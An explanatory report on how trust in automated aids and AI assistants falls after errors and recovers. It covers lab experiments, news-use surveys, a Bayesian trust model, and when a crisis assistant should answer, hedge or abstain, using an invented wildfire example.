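# How trust falls and recovers after errors, and when AI assistants should answer, hedge or decline in a crisis

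## What are trust, reliance and hedging, and why does a crisis strain them?

Research on trust in automation studies how people take help or advice from machines that are sometimes wrong. It began with autopilots, factory controllers and alarms, and now includes chatbots. An error often lowers trust more than a correct answer raises it, a pattern that has drawn particular attention and is called trust asymmetry. Builders of AI assistants (chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude) have to decide how an assistant should respond when facts are scarce. It can answer, answer with a warning about how uncertain the answer is, or decline. The choice affects what people do next, and probably how much they believe the assistant afterwards.

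### One question during a wildfire

In an invented case, a wildfire is moving towards a hillside town with two ways out. Canyon Road takes fifteen minutes and the road over the north ridge takes fifty. At three in the afternoon, a resident asks an assistant whether Canyon Road is open. The newest official information is the county's road page, which showed Canyon Road as open at two.

Suppose the assistant answers "yes" and the road is open. The resident gets out quickly and nobody is harmed, at least that day. But the answer was right partly by luck, because it rested on an hour-old page, and the resident can't see that. Next time, the resident may believe the assistant a little more than its record warrants.

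The assistant can be wrong in two ways. It can say the road is open when the fire has closed it. This is a miss, a failure to warn of something that does happen. The resident loses time at a roadblock at best and drives into the fire at worst, and the mistake also affects passengers and the crews who have to turn the cars round. The assistant can also raise a false alarm, a warning of something that does not happen, by saying the road is closed when it is open. The resident then loses thirty-five minutes and adds one more car to the north road. A false alarm usually does less harm than a miss, though not if the fire gets to the north road first.

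A hedged answer might be: "The county showed Canyon Road open at 2 p.m. That was an hour ago and may have changed, so call the county line before you leave." The resident loses minutes checking, and also has to judge how far to trust an hour-old report that the road is open when there is a fire on the hill.

With no answer at all, the resident has to look elsewhere. That costs very little if the county line picks up, and possibly a great deal if the only other source is a neighbour's guess. The company behind the assistant barely feels this one. A wrong answer can end up in the newspapers, whereas few people who got no answer and then chose badly would trace the choice back to the assistant. A company that looked only at bad publicity would probably have its assistant decline too often. (Competition from assistants that always answer pulls the other way.)

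A similar case arose in California, where a wildfire chatbot gave both a stale answer and a non-answer. The California governor's office, in *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (2025), announced "Ask CAL FIRE", a chatbot on the state fire agency's website, and promised near-real-time emergency information. Two months later The Markup, in *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025), reported that the chatbot could not provide information about evacuation orders. The think tank R Street Institute, in *Cal Fire's 'innovation theater' creates a chatbot safety risk*, reported that "I'm not sure" was a common reply to questions about evacuation orders, and that the chatbot gave containment figures for one fire that were almost a week out of date. R Street's piece is openly hostile to the project, but the two accounts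 agree about evacuation orders.

### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in automation*, the engineers Lee and See define trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Risk is part of this definition, so the resident asking about a road hardly needs trust when there is no fire and no hurry.

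Reliance is what a person does with advice: following it, ignoring it or checking it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape trust and trust shapes an intention, which a person acts on only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because doing so isn't worth the effort. Conversely, a resident with smoke at the window and no other source of information may follow an assistant that they hardly trust. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also treats reliance as an action, and lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons for it that are unrelated to trust. It is therefore hard to predict what people will do from a survey about trust, or to infer what they believed from a log of their actions.

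Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the source is. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. They cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty as a case of overtrust. Its crew failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost any benefit the controllers would have brought.

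The matching terms for behaviour are over-reliance, which is following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance, which is rejecting advice that is right. A resident who is told Canyon Road is open has over-relied if she drives there and meets a roadblock, and under-relied if she doesn't believe it and spends fifty minutes on the north road while Canyon Road is empty. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 review of how people use automation, called these "misuse" and "disuse". Misuse in their sense involves no bad intent, though the word now often means using a chatbot to do harm. They traced disuse largely to false alarms, and many of those to designers who had set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger was.

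Because these definitions judge by outcome, a resident who follows a very reliable assistant's advice on the one day it is wrong has over-relied, even if the decision was sensible. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe over-reliance more broadly, as relying on a system beyond its warranted capabilities, which is closer to the idea of a bad decision. The two definitions tend to agree over many cases, and researchers have formulas for scoring reliance across those cases.

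Lee and See add two refinements to calibration that matter in a fire. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability; with poor resolution, a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is whether trust is specific to a particular function and a particular moment. Suppose the assistant is right about roads nineteen times in twenty in an ordinary month, but only twelve times in twenty during a fire. A resident whose trust was calibrated in the ordinary month will trust the assistant far too much if they carry the same trust into the fire, even though they judged the evidence they had correctly. The same resident may still be right to trust it on how to treat a burn.

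### Declining, hedging and refusing

Abstention is declining to answer because the answer may be wrong. When a system can abstain, its coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

Suppose ten residents each ask the assistant a question during the fire, and it would get seven right and three wrong if it answered them all. For each question, it estimates the chance that its answer is right. It answers only if that estimate is above a set level, called the confidence threshold.

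| Threshold | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 | 3 | 100% | 30% | 0 |
| 75% | 6 | 5 | 1 | 60% | 17% | 2 |
| 90% | 4 | 4 | 0 | 40% | 0% | 3 |

Introducing a 75% threshold prevents two wrong answers but also withholds two right ones. Raising it to 90% prevents one more wrong answer and withholds one more right one. Whether either trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with silence, and on whether the confidence estimates are informative. If the assistant's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, a higher threshold would reduce coverage and leave selective risk at about 30% on average, so residents would get fewer answers, and those answers would be no more likely to be right.

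Hedging means giving an answer together with a statement of how uncertain or incomplete it is. Hedged answers are hard to place in a table like this one because they count towards coverage, but whether they count as wrong depends on the scorer. For example, "The county showed the road open at 2 p.m." is true even if the road closed at 2:30. A scorer who checks the statement marks it right, but one who considers where the resident ended up might not.

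Refusing a harmful request differs from abstaining, though the two can look identical on a screen. If someone asks where to light a second fire to trap the crews, the assistant should refuse, and a more accurate answer would only do more harm. A more accurate answer to the road question would help, and the reason for declining disappears once a fresh report comes in. A resident who reads only "I can't help with that" can't tell whether the assistant refused or abstained, so they don't know whether it is worth asking again in ten minutes. Evaluators who count both as "refusals" can't tell whether a fall in the total reflects better information or weaker safeguards.

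### What a crisis changes

Much of the difficulty arises because rumours spread faster than officials can verify them. One person with a phone can start a rumour that Canyon Road is blocked, but an official closure requires somebody to check the road and somebody else to log and post the closure. For the first hour or so, most of what an assistant can find about the road may be unverified. If it waits for the county, it will be late, but if it uses the posts, it will sometimes repeat a false one. Residents also repeat rumours in their questions ("now that Canyon Road has reopened, how long is the drive?"), which makes errors more likely. Many chatbots answer more than 90% of same-day multiple-choice news questions correctly but do far worse when the question contains a false premise, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026).

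Information also goes out of date quickly in a crisis. On most subjects an hour-old answer is as good as a new one, and people don't think to ask how old it is. During a fire, the age of the information may matter more than anything about the assistant itself, but readers can't tell a stale answer from a fresh one unless it has a timestamp.

Advice is harder to check in a crisis, when checking matters most. The sure way to find out whether Canyon Road is open is to drive down it. Feedback, meaning learning afterwards whether the advice was right, comes late and unevenly. A resident wrongly told that the road is open will find out at the roadblock, but one wrongly told that it is closed may take the north road and never find out, so a false alarm can pass for good advice indefinitely. Even a careful person therefore bases their trust on an incomplete record.

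The last difference is scale. Suppose a thousand residents each ask a different neighbour, and each neighbour has an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly calling a closed road open. About a hundred people are misled in every fire. Now suppose all thousand ask one assistant that has the same chance of error and gives everyone the same answer. In nine fires out of ten it misleads nobody, and in the tenth it sends all thousand towards the closed road. The average is the same, but a thousand cars at one roadblock is much worse than a hundred. Ibrahim and colleagues make a related argument that when several organisations in public safety or healthcare buy the same AI system, a shared weakness can turn into a widespread failure.

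The thousand-car case is an extreme, because chatbots don't reliably give everyone the same answer. During the Pacific tsunami alert of July 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, wrote that authorities had cancelled Hawaii's warning at 3.23 p.m. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) reports that the authorities had issued the warning at 2.43 p.m. and kept it in force until after 10.30 p.m. Four minutes after the false claim, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way. Such inconsistency limits how many people share one error, but it offers little protection. Mila Gascó-Hernandez, who studies government chatbots at the University at Albany, told The Markup that people facing a fire need both accuracy and consistency, because they won't stop to think about how to phrase the question.

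### How many people get news this way

The newest US figures come from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,166 adults in late August 2026 (Atske, 2026, *News Platform Fact Sheet*). In that survey, 15% said they get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025 (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots Has Ticked Up*). Only 3% do so often, and 65% never do. Of those who use chatbots for news, even rarely, 57% say they at least sometimes see what they think are errors. Because this figure depends on what users notice and believe to be wrong, it doesn't show how often chatbots actually make errors. In the same survey, 29% of chatbot news users said they find it easy to tell what is true, 36% find it difficult and 34% aren't sure, according to the newsletter Plainspoke (2026).

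Weekly use of chatbots for news rose worldwide from 7% to 10% in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The figures come from the institute's annual survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets (Reuters Institute, 2026). Use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* points out that the same data show no rise in the UK or the US, which seems at odds with Pew's result. Pew asks about getting news "at least sometimes" and the Reuters Institute asks about the past week, so Pew may be picking up occasional users whom a weekly question misses.

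The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, against 17% of non-users. Using chatbots may have increased people's trust, or people who already trusted chatbots may have been more likely to start using them; a single survey can't separate the two explanations. In the 27 markets where the institute asked about checking, about 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source. This suggests that a little under half of users check regularly, though the answers are self-reported and mostly describe ordinary days.

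Few people seem to turn to a chatbot first when news breaks. In a 2025 Pew poll covered in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, 1% of US adults said they do, compared with 36% who turn first to a preferred news organisation and 28% to a search engine. But search engines now show AI summaries, which 77% of US adults see at least sometimes, according to *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026). The Reuters Institute notes that Google turns its summaries off for some queries about breaking or developing news and shows links to news reports instead. This is a form of abstention that Google applies to a whole class of questions in advance.

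## How fast does trust in a machine fall after an error, and how slowly does it return?

Researchers study how trust changes by having people use a machine repeatedly and asking them along the way how much they trust it. Yang, Schemanske and Searle did this with 75 adults and a memory test in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021). Each participant looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. In each of the 40 trials that followed, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, read a computer's suggestion, made a final choice and learned whether it was right. They then marked their trust in the computer on a line, which the researchers converted to a 100-point scale. The computer was right 70% of the time for one group, 80% for another and 90% for a third. Participants knew that it made mistakes but not how many.

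On average, wrong advice lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points and right advice raised it by 1.2 to 1.9. The size of the change varied with what the person had chosen without the advice and how the trial ended.

| Person's first choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
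| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |

The fairest comparison is between trials that differ only in whether the aid's advice was right. In trials where the person was wrong, an error by the aid lowered trust by 4.2 points and a success raised it by 1.6. Where the person was right, the figures were 3.7 and 1.2, so one error cancelled roughly three successes. The size of these changes did not differ detectably between the groups, so the asymmetry held even for people who saw 12 errors in 40 trials.

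Even so, trust doesn't have to fall overall, because a decent aid is right far more often than it is wrong. If the average changes in the table simply added up, trust would hold steady with an aid that was right about 73% of the time and rise with a more reliable one. Trust ratings after the last trial were higher in the groups with more reliable aids: 57 at 70% reliability, 74 at 80% and 82 at 90%.

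### Why some errors cost more than others

Trust fell further after an error when the trial ended badly. Participants who started with the right answer and finished with the wrong one lowered their trust in the aid by 5.0 points, whereas those who kept their right answer lowered it by only 3.7. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the advice was equally wrong in both cases but participants judged it less harshly when it did no harm. The researchers found this disconcerting, since the outcome depends on the person as well as the aid.

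Outcome bias may not be the whole explanation. Participants chose whether to follow the aid, and someone who gave up a right answer for a wrong one probably trusted the aid more at that moment, or was less sure of their own memory. They may therefore have had more trust to lose. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of the bad outcome.

Right advice raised trust more when the person would have failed alone. It added 1.9 points when the person had first chosen wrongly and then corrected the answer, but 1.2 when their first answer was already right. Wrong advice seemed to lower trust more when the person had known the answer (5.0 points against 4.2), but that difference could plausibly be chance.

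In the wildfire example, a resident who can already see that Canyon Road is clear would give an assistant little credit for confirming it. They might also forgive a wrong "yes" if they happened to take the other road, although the assistant would be just as likely to repeat the mistake.

### Three successes or twenty?

The experiment that did most to start this line of work had far fewer errors. In 1992 the engineers John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, with two pumps and a heater that could be controlled by hand or automatically. Participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days and rated their trust on a 10-point scale after each one, according to Yang and colleagues. Pump faults began on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault. The loss of trust was fairly specific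 and did not extend to other controllers that worked independently of the faulty one.

Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings, which Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, later adapted for the US Air Force. With the coefficients multiplied out, it is:

trust now = 0.57 × previous trust − 0.74 × fault now + 0.30 × previous fault + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × previous performance

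Trust runs from 1 to 10 and performance from 0 to 100. The fault term is 0 when the pump works and runs from 1 to 4 when it misses its setting by 15% to 35%. The largest fault immediately lowers trust by nearly three points. If the pump then works and the plant performs as well as before, trust recovers most of the loss within one trial but remains half a point below its earlier level, and about 0.3 of a point below it after the next trial. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) likewise reports that the effects of a fault spread over several trials.

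That recovery is quick, but a real fault usually hurts performance too, which lowers trust further. Each trial here was also a whole run of the plant, so one clean trial gave people much more evidence than one correct suggestion in a memory test. When a fault persisted, trust kept falling until people understood the fault and found a way around it.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that trust returned much more slowly. They gave 88 engineering students a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the problem and, if the student agreed, carried out the repair. The main comparison of trust was between two groups of 22 students, who each worked for two hours and received 20 correct diagnoses. Both groups also received a wrong diagnosis at the end, and one group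 received another at the very start.

Trust dropped sharply after the early failure and was still lower after five correct diagnoses. It then recovered slowly but never reached the level of the group that had seen no failure. Manzey and colleagues estimated that it took about 20 good experiences to make up for a bad one. This figure is rough because students rated their trust only once every five diagnoses, and the last rating before the second failure came after 15 correct diagnoses. The second failure reduced trust less than the first.

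It is hard to reconcile "three" with "twenty" exactly, because the experiments differ in so many ways. Surprise probably explains part of the gap. Yang's participants knew from the start that the aid was imperfect and saw it fail repeatedly, so one more error told them little. The students' first failure came straight after training, when their trust was high. People often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expect machines to be flawless and so give each error too much weight, as *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests. (Whether a big reaction to a surprising error is unreasonable is a separate question, which needs a mathematical model of trust.)

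The early failure also seems to have made students less likely to over-rely on the aid, a benefit that the trust ratings don't show. Students who had experienced it later checked 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% in the group that hadn't, and the gap lasted the whole session, even as their trust recovered. Across all four groups in the experiment, 2 of the 44 students with an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 without one.

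### When trust comes back and when it doesn't

Trust also returned in simulated self-driving cars. In two experiments in *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), trust dipped after a malfunction and recovered as the drive went on, but it did not dip when the system was more transparent. Participants in *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) lost trust drastically when their car handled intersections unreliably, then gradually regained it over three more intersections if nothing else went wrong.

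Trust in human advisers also returns slowly after an error. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues ran an online experiment with simulated medical X-rays and described the adviser as an AI, an expert or a novice. According to *Imperfect Automation Schema*, by Rieger, Manzey and colleagues, trust fell after a failure and slowly rose again with correct advice, and the pattern was the same for AI and human advisers. Trust in the AI was lower than trust in human experts throughout.

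One experiment seems to contradict all of this. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked 98 people to judge whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares. The task was hard because the split was 51 to 49 and the image appeared for only 1.2 seconds. An automated aid gave its answer first. For 53 of the participants, the aid's accuracy rose by ten percentage points every 50 trials, from 50% to 100%, but their trust still declined. A post from the Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, where the researchers ran the study, reports that trust kept falling through all 300 trials, even after the aid had become perfect.

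The paper supports the main point: trust in this group fell steadily from block to block and did not pick up in the last 50 trials, when every answer was right. But the lab's post leaves out a second experiment. In that one, 49 people started with an aid that was right 70% of the time and became perfect by the fourth block. Their trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. The failure to recover therefore applies to an aid that began as a coin toss, which is a much worse start than one error or even a dozen. (The comparison is a little loose, because the researchers recruited the second group separately instead of assigning people to the two at random.)

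The lack of feedback probably matters as much as the bad start. Nobody told participants whether they or the aid had been right, so those who decided the aid was useless had little reason to keep watching it and no easy way to notice that it had improved. The lab also favours this explanation in its post. Participants seem to have judged the aid poorly even at the beginning. In the first block, those with the 70% aid trusted it less than those with the 50% aid trusted theirs. Yang's participants learned the result after every trial, so they could update their trust as they went.

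Even so, the people whose trust kept falling became more accurate as the aid improved, so they were presumably still taking its advice some of the time. Rittenberg and colleagues couldn't measure this directly because they did not record what people chose before seeing the advice. But as with the students who went on checking, trust and reliance did not change together.

A resident in a fire may be more like Rittenberg's participants than Yang's. If an assistant gives several useless answers in the first hour and then gets access to live road data, the resident has no obvious way to learn that it has improved unless someone tells them or they see the new answers proved right.

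### People who don't follow the average

These figures are averages, and some people behave quite differently. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, had 130 people search drone photographs for a human figure while keeping a drifting circle in the centre of a separate screen. An automated detector helped them over 100 trials and was right between 62% and 70% of the time. Participants fell into three clusters. The "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust roughly as a statistical rule for learning from evidence would predict, and the "oscillators" swung widely. The "disbelievers" had very little trust in the detector and were the least likely to follow it without looking for themselves. For this last group, it may not be useful to ask how many successes make up for an error.

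The same experiment shows that a single reliability figure doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed threats. The 62% detector raised 36 false alarms and missed 2 threats. The 70% detector raised 20 false alarms and missed 10 threats, though there were more threats to find. The 70% detector is better by overall accuracy, but a person who mainly fears missing a threat might not consider it better.

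### How far the laboratory results carry

Most of the ratings come from a single question or slider, which is quick enough to repeat but crude. Yang and colleagues also gave participants two longer questionnaires at the end. The 80% group scored 17 points higher than the 70% group on the slider, but only about 3 points higher on the questionnaires. One questionnaire includes items about deception and integrity, and a few mistakes in a picture test might not affect those answers much. The slider ratings may reflect the aid's recent performance more than trust in a fuller sense.

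Measuring trust on a scale with a maximum can also exaggerate the difference between falls and gains when people start out confident. In the driving study with intersections, people who reported good experiences with such cars started at about 89 out of 100, so they could gain at most 11 points but lose up to 89. This limit can't explain all of the asymmetry, since it also appeared among Yang's participants, many of whom were well below the maximum.

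The stakes in these experiments were tiny. Yang and colleagues paid a bonus of one to five dollars for good performance, and nobody in any of the experiments could get hurt. If trust requires something to be at risk, the experiments tested a mild form of it. Errors reduce trust more when they end badly, so a dangerous error might well reduce it by more than five points, but these experiments didn't measure how much more.

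The sessions were also short. Yang's 40 trials took most people about nine minutes, and the longest of Manzey's sessions lasted two hours. Manzey and colleagues point out that people normally form these habits over months or years. In the laboratory, participants had to continue to the next trial after an error. Someone who uses an assistant every day might dismiss an occasional error, or might stop using the assistant after a bad one and never see the successes that would restore their trust.

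## Is the faster fall a bias, or what a sensible learner would do?

The best-known statement of trust asymmetry comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic, writing about nuclear power. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that trust usually grows slowly and that a single mishap can destroy it, which became known as the asymmetry principle. He blamed public conflicts over hazards on the way participatory democracy works, amplified by technological and social changes that destroy trust, rather than on ignorance or irrationality. To decide whether a fast fall in trust is a mistake, it helps to know how far an unbiased person's trust would fall on the same evidence.

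### Slovic's survey

In April 1992 Slovic asked people to imagine a nuclear power plant in their community and gave them 45 invented news items about it. They said whether each item would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, and by how much. The survey's archive record, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998), shows that respondents rated each item as though it were the only one. The answers are therefore people's forecasts of their own reactions, and the survey did not track anyone's trust over time.

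Slovic's 1993 paper reported only how many people chose the most extreme answers. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) gives averages for all the answers, on a scale from −7 to +7. Bad news lowered trust by 4.73 on average and good news raised it by 3.07, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1, well below the 3 to 1 that Yang and colleagues found with a computer aid. The effect also varied greatly between items, with some good news raising trust considerably and some bad news, such as the plant giving nothing to local charities, lowering it only slightly.

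Slovic thought bad events had more effect partly because they are more visible. An accident or a lie is a definite incident, whereas a day of safe operation hardly seems like an event. He also thought that people give bad news more weight and find it more believable. Eiser and White describe a later experiment that supports the point about belief, in which people were more willing to trust a message that a food colouring was harmful than one that it was safe. Rozin and Royzman, in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, argue that people and animals give more weight to bad things in most areas of life. For example, a cockroach ruins a good meal, but adding good food to a plate of cockroaches doesn't make it appetising.

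Some of the extra weight given to bad news may be justified, because bad news can be stronger evidence than good news. Suppose inspectors find falsified records in 1% of years at a well-run plant and 20% of years at a badly run one. A year with falsified records is twenty times as likely at the badly run plant, while a clean year is only about 1.24 times as likely at the well-run one (99% against 80%). Someone weighing this evidence correctly would need about fourteen clean years to cancel one bad year, because 1.24 multiplied by itself fourteen times is about twenty.

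If this is right, the asymmetry should shrink when the good news is more general. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, tested something close to this by separating specific incidents from general policies, such as careful selection and training of staff. In Slovic's data, bad incidents moved trust about twice as much as good ones (5.10 against 2.50), but bad policies moved it only a little more than good ones (4.35 against 3.64). In a second study, designed for the purpose and scored from −3 to +3, bad policies moved trust about as much as good ones (1.68 against 1.69), but bad incidents still moved it much more than good ones (1.55 against 0.83). A fixed tendency to overweight bad news would have produced a gap for policies as well as incidents.

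### News that fits what people already think

Slovic's result has another possible explanation. Many people already disliked nuclear power, so the bad news also fit their existing view. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys, covering the nuclear and food industries. Both the type of news and people's earlier trust affected how much they trusted the industry afterwards. In the nuclear survey, people with little trust in the industry saw good news as less positive than trusting people did, and found bad news more informative than good news.

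Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, tried to separate the two explanations in a British survey of 396 people about genetically modified food. Bad events again affected trust more than good ones. Because British opinion leaned against such food, this could have reflected either a negativity bias (giving bad news more weight in general) or a confirmatory bias (favouring news that fits one's beliefs). People with clear views on either side interpreted events in line with those views, but people in the middle still reacted more to bad events. Confirmatory bias therefore explained most of the pattern, though negativity bias may still matter among the undecided, who have no firm view to confirm.

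The asymmetry can reverse. White and Eiser described six good and six bad events to people, and said they had happened in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. According to Eiser and White, bad news had a larger effect than good news for nuclear power, but the opposite was true for pharmaceuticals.

The Chernobyl accident in 1986 also changed opinion less than the asymmetry principle might suggest. Shortly before it, Eiser and two colleagues had surveyed people living about 16 kilometres from a nuclear plant, and they contacted the same people again afterwards. Opposition to nuclear power had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes strongly predicted their later ones. Eiser and White also point out that trust in public institutions fell steeply between the 1950s and the 1970s but then levelled out, whereas if one failure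 were enough to end trust, there would soon be none left.

### A learner who only keeps count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model that makes it possible to calculate what an unbiased learner would do. The learner keeps two running scores, α for successes and β for failures. Together they define a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each level of reliability between 0 and 1 seems. The curve narrows as the scores grow, and its mean is the learner's trust, *t*:

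t = α / (α + β)

The learner adds w_s to α after a success and w_f to β after a failure. If both weights are 1, this is the standard Bayesian rule for estimating a fixed success rate, which gives successes and failures equal weight.

The faster fall appears even so. Let N be the total score, α + β, and let both weights equal w. The change after a single success or failure is then:

rise = (α + w)/(N + w) − α/N = w(1 − t)/(N + w)

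fall = α/N − α/(N + w) = wt/(N + w)

Dividing the second by the first gives:

fall / rise = t / (1 − t)

A learner whose trust is 0.8 therefore loses four times as much trust from a failure as they gain from a success. At 0.9 the ratio is nine to one. At 0.5 the two changes are equal, and below that a success moves trust more than a failure does. Surprising results change trust more, so someone who already expects the right answer learns little from getting it.

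Suppose a resident has asked the wildfire assistant about roads ten times and received eight right answers and two wrong ones, so α = 8, β = 2 and trust is 0.80. The table shows how trust changes next if the resident counts errors and successes equally, and if each error counts three times as much as a success.

| What happens next | Trust if w_f = 1 | Trust if w_f = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 0.82 | 0.82 |
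| One wrong answer | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| One wrong answer, then four right | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| One wrong answer, then twelve right | 0.87 | 0.80 |

With equal weights, the resident needs four right answers to get back to 0.80 after the error. That is reasonable, because trust of 0.80 means expecting four right answers for every wrong one. If errors count three times as much, recovery takes twelve right answers. In general, the number of successes needed is (w_f / w_s) × t / (1 − t), however much experience the learner already has.

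An equal-weight learner whose trust stood at 0.95 before an error would need about twenty successes to return to that level. Manzey and colleagues' rough estimate of twenty for the students running a space capsule is therefore compatible with unbiased learning, if the students began with very high trust. The model also explains why a second failure might lower trust less than the first. After the error and four right answers, the resident's trust is back at 0.80, but it is now based on fifteen experiences instead of ten. Another error would lower it by 5 points, compared with 7 for the first.

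The opinion surveys fit this model less well. People generally trusted pharmaceutical companies more than nuclear ones, so an equal-weight learner should have reacted more strongly to bad news about pharmaceuticals, but White and Eiser found the opposite. The model's learner sees each success or failure directly, whereas the survey respondents read reports, which they could doubt. Doubting a surprising report can be sensible when its source may be wrong, but it can also be a way of protecting an opinion, and the surveys don't show which the respondents were doing.

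The undecided people in Poortinga and Pidgeon's survey are also a problem for the equal-weight model. If their trust was near 0.5, good and bad events should have moved it about equally, yet bad events had more effect. These people seem to have given bad news extra weight. However, an intermediate attitude to genetically modified food isn't quite the same as trust of 0.5, and the bad events may have carried more information than the good ones.

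### Where trust settles

Over a long run with a source whose reliability, r, never changes, the starting scores stop mattering and Guo and Yang's model settles at:

long-run trust = r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

With equal weights, this equals r. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, trust settles at 0.90. At that level, each error lowers trust nine times as much as a success raises it, but successes are nine times as common, so the two balance. If errors are given three times the weight of successes, trust in the same assistant settles at 0.75. For an assistant that is right 70% of the time, it settles at 0.44, so the resident would expect a wrong answer more often than a right one, even though the assistant is usually right.

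A person whose trust rose and fell by equal steps would look more even-handed but would judge sources less accurately. Their trust in any source that was right more than half the time would climb towards its maximum, because the rises would outnumber the falls. They would end up almost completely trusting a source that was right only 60% of the time.

The fact that trust falls faster than it recovers does not by itself show that people are irrational. A better test is whether their trust settles below the source's true reliability after enough experience with it. This test requires a source whose reliability stays constant and a measure of trust on the same scale as reliability, and few experiments have both.

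Guo and Yang fitted their model to 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. The drones detected threats with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability. The fitted weight for failures was generally larger than the weight for successes, which suggests that most of them reacted more strongly to errors than an equal-weight learner would. The model predicted trust ratings fairly well, with a typical error of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's equation from the pasteurisation experiment.

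Four of the 39 participants did not fit the model at all and almost always reported very low trust. Guo and Yang called this type "disbelievers", a name Chung and Yang later used for a similar group. These four clearly fail the test, because their trust stayed near zero with drones that were right at least 70% of the time. But negativity bias is an odd description of them, because the drones' successes seem to have hardly affected their trust.

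### What three to one implies

An equal-weight learner whose trust is 0.75 would show the same three-to-one ratio that Yang and colleagues found in their memory test, and many participants' trust was close to that level. The table compares the average trust rating after the last trial with what the Beta model would imply. The last two columns are rough calculations made for this report from the published averages; Yang and colleagues did not fit the model to these data.

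| Aid's reliability | Final trust (0–100) | Fall ÷ rise for an equal-weight learner at that trust | Weight on failures that would make trust settle there (successes = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 73.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 81.6 | 4.4 | 2.0 |

The middle column averages a little under three, so ordinary learning could account for most of the measured asymmetry. But trust ended below the aid's reliability in all three groups, which suggests that participants gave errors some extra weight. At face value, they counted an error as between 1.4 and 2 successes, a much smaller bias than "three to one" seems to imply.

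There are several reasons for caution. The slider ran from no trust to complete trust, and a mark at 74 doesn't necessarily mean someone expected the aid to be right 74% of the time. Forty trials may also have been too few for trust to settle, and if it was still rising at the end, these weights are too high. The model also predicts a larger ratio of falls to rises in the groups with higher trust. Yang and colleagues found no detectable difference in the size of the changes between groups, though with 75 people in three groups, they could have missed one.

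A few people with almost no trust may also be pulling down the averages. If one person in ten reported zero and everyone else reported 70, the 70% group would average 63. That would explain about half of the group's shortfall without any bias among the other nine.

A low rating is not always a mistake, either. Trust in Lee and See's sense involves vulnerability, so a person may give a lower rating because an error would do serious harm, while still believing that the aid is right 80% of the time. Rozin and Royzman describe a related argument by the psychologist Guido Peeters and colleagues that it makes sense to expect good events but watch for bad ones, because bad events are rarer but more urgent. A resident deciding whether to drive down Canyon Road should care more about a miss than about a routine success. It is still better to judge how harmful an error would be separately from how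 often errors happen, because a resident who lets the possible harm lower their estimate of how often the assistant is right will also underestimate it on questions where little is at stake.

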